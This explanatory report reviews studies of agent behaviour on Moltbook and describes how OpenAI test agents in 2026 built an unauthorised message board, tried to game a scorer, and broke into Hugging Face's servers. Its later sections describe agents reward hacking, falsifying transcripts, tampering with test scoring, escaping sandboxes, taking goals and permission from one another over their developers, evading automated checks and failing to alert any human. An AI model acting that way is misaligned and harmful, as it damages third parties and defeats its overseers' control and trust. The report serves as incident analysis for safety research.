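Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts in communities devoted to other subjects that discussed the flood of minting posts, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs" (machine-readable code). Some complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached. Agents criticised behaviour they considered out of place, which is part of what makes a convention a norm. But the site held nearly 600,000 minting posts, about 2,000 for every complaint, and there is no evidence that any agent stopped minting because another objected.

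Owners have more reason to care whether agents warn one another about dangerous advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They classified 18.4% of the posts as "action-inducing" and found that these drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts.

The 18.4% figure counts every post that contains any term from a list that includes "do", "use", "run" and "should", so it doesn't measure how often posts gave harmful instructions. Both "you should read this poem" and a command that deletes an owner's files would count. It is unknown how many of the 7,173 posts could have harmed anyone, or whether any agent carried out what they described.

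The researchers also identified warnings by keywords, such as "unsafe" and "risky". If one agent explains how to check a downloaded skill and another replies that unknown skills are risky, the method counts the second agent as enforcing a norm against the first, although the two agree. Even with this broad count, cautionary replies were less common than endorsements, and most comments were neither. The sample also includes few comments, about one for every seven posts, while Li and colleagues had more than six per post for much the same period.

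Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. They looked mainly at votes and counted 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. Their classifier labelled some material toxic, manipulative or malicious, and the ten accounts with the most of it had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Agents may well object in comments now and then but hardly ever cast the downvotes that would push a bad post down the page. Such objections protect other agents poorly, because an agent that reads the top posts without opening the comments never sees them. A warning also doesn't have to come from a community norm. Developers train models to caution against unsafe actions, so an agent that had never visited Moltbook might have written the same reply.

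### Do agents teach one another?

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, treated the site as a learning community, like the forums where programmers help each other. After removing spam, they had 231,080 posts from 27 January to 16 February and 1.55 million comments. Some of the material looks useful. In one popular post, an agent described turning a doctor's medical newsletter into a podcast for the drive to work. Another post reported that a scan of 286 publicly shared skills had found one, disguised as a weather tool, that stole passwords.

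The agents made about nine statements for every question, whereas questions drive much of the discussion in human learning communities. Of the comments, 93% were separate responses rather than parts of an exchange, a pattern the team calls "parallel monologue".

Interest also faded quickly. The average post received 31.7 comments in the first eleven days, 8.3 in the next three days and 1.7 in the following week, when more than half of posts got none. Moltbook had meanwhile deleted 57,093 posts, most of them token spam, but the discussion did not recover. Chen and colleagues found some criticism among the agents, who mocked generic, insincere posts as the work of a "LinkedIn Molty". A widely read post complained that the site rewarded posts for getting reactions rather than for being true or useful.

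These posts show what agents offered to teach. To show that other agents learned from them, a study would have to find, for example, that agents that had read the podcast post could build a podcast faster than similar agents that had not, or that readers of the security warning removed the weather tool. Neither result would appear in the public record unless an agent reported it. Comment counts are no substitute for such a study, because De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that about half of all the comments they had stored were on the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded.

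### The site's own instructions

Some changes in behavior that look like social learning came from the instruction files that agents fetch from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of these files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They identified six changes to the files and compared activity before and after each one, usually over seven-day periods.

On 8 February the site limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March a rewritten checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%. Someone who saw only the posts might have concluded that the agents had learned from one another to be less active.

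The team concludes that, in general, agents obey firm limits but ignore advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. In the main example, the files had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but the checklist did not include upvoting until March, and 97.3% of comments in the data had no upvotes. The March change gives this explanation little support, though it is plausible. After upvoting was added, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same checklist made answering replies to one's own posts the top priority, but agents returned to their threads no more often than before. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so they may have missed a slower effect.

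These comparisons also lack a group of agents that kept the old instructions. On 14 February the site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and such posts fell by 83%. But bulk posting had surged two or three days earlier and could have subsided without the ban. A fairer test would give the new instructions to a random half of the agents and compare the two halves over the same week.

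Owners' private prompts are harder to control for, because no archive keeps them. If a hundred owners tell their agents to promote the same token, the agents will start to write alike even if they never read each other's posts. Shared models have a similar effect. Through all six changes, agents kept describing themselves in much the same way, and 62% of profiles mentioned AI or technology. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute such habits to the underlying models.

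### Why the studies disagree

Moltbook changed so quickly that studies a few weeks apart describe very different places:

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts with at least one comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 94.6% | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 81% | Not given |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 40.4% | 3.3% |

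The periods overlap and the teams cleaned their data differently, so small differences in the table mean little. The large fall after the first days is real, and automated accounts probably explain much of it. Token-minting posts that nobody answers lower the share of posts with comments. Accounts that comment everywhere lower reciprocity, because they address many agents that never address them back. Two such accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote about 331,000 of the 1.8 million comments that Li and colleagues collected. Li and colleagues' tests of influence end on 8 February, the day before the large wave of minting, while more than half the posts in *MoltNet* are minting commands.

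The teams also studied agents at different levels. Li and colleagues tracked individual agents over many posts, whereas the findings on hostility and warnings concern single replies, and those on customs concern whole communities. A community can change even if none of its members do. Chen and colleagues saw comments become more positive as activity declined, and suggest casual participants had left while committed ones stayed. Someone who measured only the average tone could have mistaken this for agents learning to be polite.

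None of the teams measured whether agents achieved a task together. The closest thing to a joint task was the minting wave, when hundreds of thousands of posts in one format appeared on a single day. Li and colleagues took an earlier burst of token minting as a sign that agents can coordinate rapidly when there is something to gain. But owners hoping for a profit could each have set a program to mint tokens, without any agent adjusting to another.

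The most serious gap is that Moltbook's public data do not record what an agent read before it wrote. When two agents use the same phrase, one may have copied the other, or both may have taken it from their training. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies a public wiki whose record does show what was on display before each edit. Agents under test at OpenAI left messages there in May and June 2026. They remembered nothing from one test to the next, yet they chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how often each option appeared in front of them.

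## OpenAI's test agents build their own message board, July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody at the company had approved. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' *transcripts* (records of what each agent read, reasoned and did) survive, so investigators could trace a message from the agent that wrote it to an agent that acted on it. Moltbook's public data do not allow this.

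Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

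### Impossible tasks and the first board

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can attack software, made up of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a *flag*. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%).

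OpenAI ran every agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They all used the same copy, so an agent could leave something there for others to find.

The first known message dates from 12 May, when OpenAI was training new models. An agent that needed a protein database file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, places the first note within a day of 7 May, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agent on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and left a file in the store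 by accident.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. According to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026), OpenAI's Eric Wallace compared the growth in messages to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. On 11 June, by Willison's timeline of the talk, OpenAI began training a highly persistent model that could read the messages earlier models had left. This was apparently the model OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1). About 95% of the agents later involved in the July attack ran on IM1, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

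An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that ExploitGym agents had turned the store into a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the volume of activity crashed the store. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 6 July, wiping the messages in the process, and resumed the tests the next day. The historian Rutger Bregman claims that staff repaired the store without recognising the board. This seems right about the leaders who handled the crash, but some of their colleagues had already recognised it.

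*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described agents working together for months before the attack. The practice lasted about two months, but no single group of agents worked together that long. The July agents were new runs, and the old messages were gone. Any continuity came mainly from IM1's training, which took place while the earlier board existed.

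### The request for help on 8 July

OpenAI restarted the tests with tens of thousands of agents. By about 17:00 UTC on 8 July, a few of them had found a way to leave each other messages again, but their board stayed small. A different agent, which did not know about that board, started the one that grew.

That agent had discovered that it could create folders in the store. It was probably making its first ones at 16:01, when OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board. About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use affected only data that the program under attack then threw away. At about 23:00 it created a folder named `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. PHASEONE came from the program's name, ARV010841 was the weakness, and "no consumer" meant that nothing used the data. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841.

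Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about 22 each. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July. They were still a small minority of all the agents being tested, and most had hard tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

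Excluding files, about 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked for something, 7,000 reported results and 4,000 coordinated work. Many seem too short for an outsider to understand, but other agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

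### The flag that agents thought they could not use

Within an hour of the request for help, an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task from published information. Another agent, V8SAME, later confirmed that this worked. From then on, agents on the board could have handed in correct flags and passed.

The agents did not expect to pass, because they had read in the ExploitGym paper that an agent must obtain the correct flag by using the intended weakness. They inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flag.

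An agent that had seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned". It assumed the scorer would find where the flag first appeared in its transcript and disqualify the agent, however convincing its later work looked. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most activity on the board was aimed at defeating this imagined check. The agents tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, tamper with the scorer and falsify their own transcripts.

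### Names, replies and mailboxes

The board had no accounts, so an agent could post under any name. Agents usually named themselves after their tasks and added letters to tell duplicates apart, so 23619B, 23619E and 23619F were probably all working on the same task. Some duplicates formed teams.

Each message was the name of a folder, so the sender had to fit everything into one line. Agents began messages with "zz" because their tool for listing the store sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, which put messages ahead of ordinary folders. A word for the type of message, such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER, came next, often with the names of the sender and the recipient. A question usually ended with a label for the reply, so that the asking agent could find it among thousands of entries. Agents split files into pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The roughly 5,200 files that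 investigators identified from the week to 13 July took up more than 970,000 entries.

As the board grew, reading it became slow. By the evening of 9 July, the list of names alone took up 14 megabytes. An agent called AIC71C created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced this on the board, but nobody ever used the mailbox.

About five hours later 23619E had the same idea, apparently without knowing of AIC71C's attempt. It noted in its reasoning that this departed from the existing convention. A few minutes after announcing its own inbox, it tried to reply to 23619B through an inbox, found that 23619B didn't have one, and went back to posting on the main list. Five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By 11 July 23619B had an inbox too, and the two agents were using both.

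In the first clear case of copying, an agent looked inside an inbox that another agent had created seven minutes earlier under the name H3BLOSC. It reasoned that an inbox of its own would hold far fewer entries than the main list, so it made one, which eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone into mailboxes, according to an automatic count.

This is much better evidence of a spreading convention than similar-looking posts on Moltbook, because the transcript shows an agent finding another agent's inbox, giving a reason to copy it and then copying it. A good idea and an announcement were not enough to make the first mailbox work, because a mailbox is useful only if other agents put messages in it. 23619E had a partner that eventually did.

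### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents also shared files, stolen credentials and computers that any one of them could spoil for the rest. They developed a few commands to prevent this. HOLD meant wait or leave something alone, GO meant proceed, and VETO blocked a proposal. The "owner" of a file or piece of work was the agent responsible for it. No agent could enforce any of these rules.

Many agents followed them anyway. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent called JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the reasoning of another agent, which decided to respect the hold and wait for a GO.

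In one case, a team made an altered copy of a test program. Its members could solve the copy but not the original, and they stored it where they hoped the test system would load it. An agent the team called B owned the stored file, and only B was supposed to change it. The file disappeared, B did not respond, and the team had to decide what to do.

Agent D had its own copy and used the wait to test it. It then considered whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. If B was still working on the file, the two agents could overwrite each other's work. Some of the team wanted to wait, but D judged that the consensus favoured going ahead. It also remembered that C had once waited for a set time before putting a file back. D did the same, announcing a countdown so that others could object. Nobody did, and D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked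 D for taking over and said it would stop writing to the file and only monitor it.

A careful human team might have handled an absent colleague much the same way. But the file existed to cheat the test, and D asked only other agents for permission. The work had also not succeeded by 13 July, since the investigators never saw the test system load an altered program.

The rules failed in other cases. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. During the attack, an agent complained that OURC817C was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

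At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. An agent called CDA23 soon began to use *digital signatures*. The sender signs a message with a secret key and publishes a matching key, which others can use to check that the signature was made with the secret one. Nineteen agents published keys between 07:33 and 09:51 that morning, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

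A valid signature shows that a message comes from whoever first published the key, but not that the instruction is sensible or that the sender had authority to give it. It also helps only if readers check it. One agent wondered whether to verify a signature, went ahead without doing so, and reported that it had acted on a signed authorisation.

### A coordinator and its recruits

About ten hours after the request for help, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger *budget*, the amount of work an agent may do before its run ends. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The new agent asked for its predecessor's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research and posted a file of its findings.

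PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The coordinator was influential but not in command. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July and only about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Assignments were only requests, since the sender could not reward or punish the recipient.

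Some assignments were to find volunteers for experiments. A run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent never sees how the scorer handles it. Agent 49903 realised that agents could leave a small program behind to report to the board while the scorer ran. An agent that did this would learn nothing from it, and a fault in the program could make the agent fail its task.

Agents near the end of their budgets made the first attempts on 9 July. Several set off false alarms and apologised to the board. A few programs reported back, but usually showed only that something had read the flag. When agent 49903's turn came, it decided that the risk outweighed the benefit and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

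Interest in the project faded until PHASEONE[big] put long-running agents in charge of it and told them to recruit others that had little budget left. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early the next day, about a dozen agents offered ideas or code to a recruit called URI23816B. Its program worked and sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

In other experiments, the agent that ran them was almost certain to fail. To test whether the system would load an easier program, an agent had to shut down the one it was supposed to attack, with no way to restore it. One coordinating agent gave the go-ahead only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment and then tried to postpone it for two hours. ARVO36861B urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result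 could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Recruiters also approached agents that were not close to finishing. One of them, EARLY[big], had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance to pass, but other agents persuaded it to end its run early for an experiment whose outcome is unknown.

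### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the agents' search for information about the scorer. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, with records of AI agents taking a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. The agents then broke in by combining exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws.

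At about 04:40 on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Another agent repeated this and posted its version, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. That afternoon JAN183411 ran its own commands on the company's servers. It became one of several coordinators that assigned agents to different "lanes" of the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

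The agents did not find what they needed to fool the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including important coordinators such as JAN183411. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July.

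### What the group achieved and where it failed

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The case is strongest for the experiments on the scorer, because an agent cannot observe what happens after its own run ends and needs others to receive the report. Handing over notes also let research continue after an agent used up its budget.

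The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence. The same agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract private data, so part of the success came from one capable agent. Running thousands of agents also makes it more likely that at least one finds a flaw, even if they never communicate. Sharing clearly helped after that, because other agents could build on each discovery within hours. Nobody has run the same number of agents without a board, so it is unknown how much the board added.

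The group also wasted a lot of effort. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents invented both the message board and the mailbox twice. Some repetition was useful, because agents checked one another's discoveries by reproducing them. The group was looking for a general way past the scorer but had not found one by 13 July.

The group corrected some of its mistakes quickly. Agents' sandboxes occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, and an early theory was that they had run out of memory. The theory lost support when other agents reported crashes with plenty of memory free. An agent called OUR057A then predicted when the next wave of crashes would come, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. After an agent called 53927 tried to cause a crash and never returned, its peers told everyone not to repeat the test.

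The false belief about the scorer lasted much longer, probably because agents received no evidence against it. An agent that submitted a calculated flag and passed could not come back and tell the others. Newcomers learned the belief from the board as established fact. A calculated flag "may fail", according to one message, but PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict. The agents' errors were correlated, since nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper.

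The belief especially hurt the recruits. Agents gave up their runs because they thought seeing the flag had already ruined their scores, when they could have passed by submitting it. OpenAI concluded that all this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score". The investigators did not closely study what agents finally submitted, so it is unclear how many passed with a calculated flag anyway.

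OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could attack software without cheating, so higher scores would not have helped it. Even agents that helped each other find intended solutions made the test less informative, because it was supposed to measure each agent separately. The agents were an insular group that coordinated effectively in some respects but achieved nothing OpenAI wanted.

### How the investigators worked

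Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and 16 August. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the May board, the later break-in to OpenAI's research systems and the quality of the company's response. The team did not check OpenAI's own report.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and gave feedback on its emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions.

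The team at first had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and for another six it found only the agent. Some parts of individual runs are still missing, and at least 96 transcripts contain actions that agents falsified, though all the falsifications that the team found were small tests.

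The interpretation of the transcripts is less reliable. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed no lies but could not rule out that it had misled them.

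The figure of 1,200 participants is fairly reliable, because a simple text search identified the agents that had used the board. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on these analysts, because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted IM1, so the investigators could not run it to see what the same agents would have done without a board.

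## Why agents joined the board, why few refused, and what OpenAI changed

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A few refused, and none told a human. OpenAI attributes the behaviour largely to training that had rewarded cheating and taught models to work with other agents. It has since tightened its security and monitoring and begun to change its training. In September, outside researchers revealed a second board, on a German wiki, which makes it less likely that the July events were a one-off.

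### What the agents wanted

The agents' chains of thought are the best evidence of why they joined. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour for newcomers, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. The model tagged every motive an agent expressed, so most agents count in several rows:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
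| Getting the scorer's code, or information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts, in private data | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

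The investigators had no time to check the tags closely. The 100 agents also read the same board within the same hour, so they hardly made 100 independent decisions.

The scorer mattered so much to the agents because they wrongly believed it would reject a flag they had calculated. Few had a clear idea how Hugging Face's data would help. JAN183411, which became a coordinator of the attack, reasoned that records of earlier attempts might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed. It also reasoned that it had enough budget left to help others.

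The tags record why agents joined the attack, and only 21 agents mentioned helping peers. That looks low for a group whose members shared their discoveries and sometimes gave up their own chances of passing, but an agent that joined to raise its own score could still share what it found. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using the others' work without contributing.

In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators often found agents acknowledging that what they or others were doing was unintended. They found none that mistook the attack for part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". An agent that keeps to the rules will fail an impossible task, and this one also took its peers' behaviour as a sign that the attack was acceptable. Their behaviour was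 a poor sign, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and many were following one another. It must still have looked convincing to a newcomer, since more than 90% of the 533 established agents on the board took part.

### How a peer's "GO" became permission

OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but first decided against it, reasoning that its instructions were to attack the target program and not an outside company. While it was paused, another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead.

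A GO could confirm that nobody else was using a shared file or server, but no other agent on the board could say whether OpenAI would allow the action. The agent had asked itself whether OpenAI would allow it, then accepted a GO as the answer.

Its training may have made this mistake easier. OpenAI trains its models to divide a task among several agents through an official tool, where instructions from another agent are often legitimate. Messages on the board looked much the same, although their senders had no authority. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions. One researcher mentioned this training to them as a possible reason, but they did not investigate whether it was the cause.

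### Refusals and vetoes

Some agents read the board and left. One saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. Another called it "clearly infrastructure hacking" and also declined. OpenAI quotes both but does not say how many agents left. Of the 533 established agents, at most 53 stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work rather than refusing.

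Other agents refused only part of what the group was doing. One found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

The clearest dispute was over an email. An agent found that it could send mail from a computer the group had taken over, and considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be *social engineering* (manipulating people to get past security), so it asked the board to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan, and the first agent dropped it.

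38148c, the agent whose discoveries had started the attack on Hugging Face, was willing to help break into a company's servers but objected to deceiving a person by email. Its veto shows that agents could enforce a norm their developers would have welcomed, but it also stopped one of the few messages that might have alerted someone outside.

OpenAI says some agents went further and took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but it gives no details. These agents, like the attackers, were acting on their own authority, though developers may find them more sympathetic.

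### Why no agent alerted a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about hacking or cheating by other agents. They found between three and six, less than 0.5% of the total. None of those agents went on to tell a human.

Loyalty to the group may have played a part. One agent that saw a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but posted the call on the board, as though the board were the responsible authority. But a loyal group would have had a reason to hide from people, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of hiding. Agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks, but they seem to have given little thought to human readers.

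Some agents did not report the breach because they had no channel for doing so. "We can notify? No user," one agent reasoned when it came across evidence of the breach. But agents that spent days looking for ways to influence the scorer did not look for a way to reach a person.

Narrow attention to the task is the explanation that best fits the evidence. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but dropped the idea because that was not its task. Narrow attention would also explain why so few agents thought of reporting, which the lack of a way to report cannot explain. Training had given them little reason to think of it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *What Happened* that models could not earn any reward by saying a task was broken in the impossible training tasks of May.

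This conclusion is tentative because it rests on an AI model's summaries of the reasons in a few cases, and agents may not write down everything that affects a decision. A better test would give the same agents an obvious way to contact a person during an impossible task. If most of them used it, the lack of one mattered more than the July transcripts suggest.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

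OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The first comes from *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and high-scoring behaviour, including cheating, becomes more likely. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent broke into the system that held the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to IM1, the model behind most of the July attack, and found that this kind of probing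 had become more common as the run went on.

Developers want agents that keep working on hard problems, and in July the agents rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to join the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning or if their task was difficult. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

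OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of its training for teamwork. In rare cases, agents without the official tool began to cooperate anyway. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. IM1 also trained while the first message board was in use, so it may have learned directly that a board can help.

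Goals then spread through the board. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noticed the change and reasoned that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

All this is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's review of old training records. The technical report doesn't compare the model with a similar one trained without the rewarded cheats or the teamwork, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

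People at OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. The team that saw an agent using the first board in late May had seen forbidden internet access as well, but the leaders who let the tests resume in July did not hear about this. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

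### A second board, on a German wiki

On 4 September, nine days after OpenAI published its account, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen released *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They belong to the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. Von Arx and Byrd told Reuters they had been searching the internet in late August for signs of agents acting without permission.

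They found about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Counts range from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because some reports count edits and others posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that the agents used about 3,700 names over six weeks. One agent can use several names, so the number of agents is uncertain.

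The agents were not supposed to write on the public internet. According to tbreak's timeline, they first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. In June, activity rose sharply as agents began to address one another and pool their answers. At about the same time, other OpenAI agents were using the first board in the company's software store.

Reports disagree about what the agents were meant to be doing. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing their hacking skills. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, described the test as some kind of web research. Later finds fit Willison's description better. Fortune (2026) reported traces of the same agents on a dozen more websites, including over 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by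 a high school teacher to leave each other helpful links. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites a week after the first report.

At first the link to OpenAI was an inference. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though anyone could have chosen such a name. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed the link, acknowledging that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed this.

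It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki, and the researchers infer that staff discovered the board and shut the agents down. OpenAI's statement did not give a date, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not address the accusation against executives.

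OpenAI regards the episode as a kind of misalignment (models not following human intentions) that it had already disclosed. It also argues that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives weight to the point about standards, because a dormant wiki full of posts does not clearly fit European reporting categories either.

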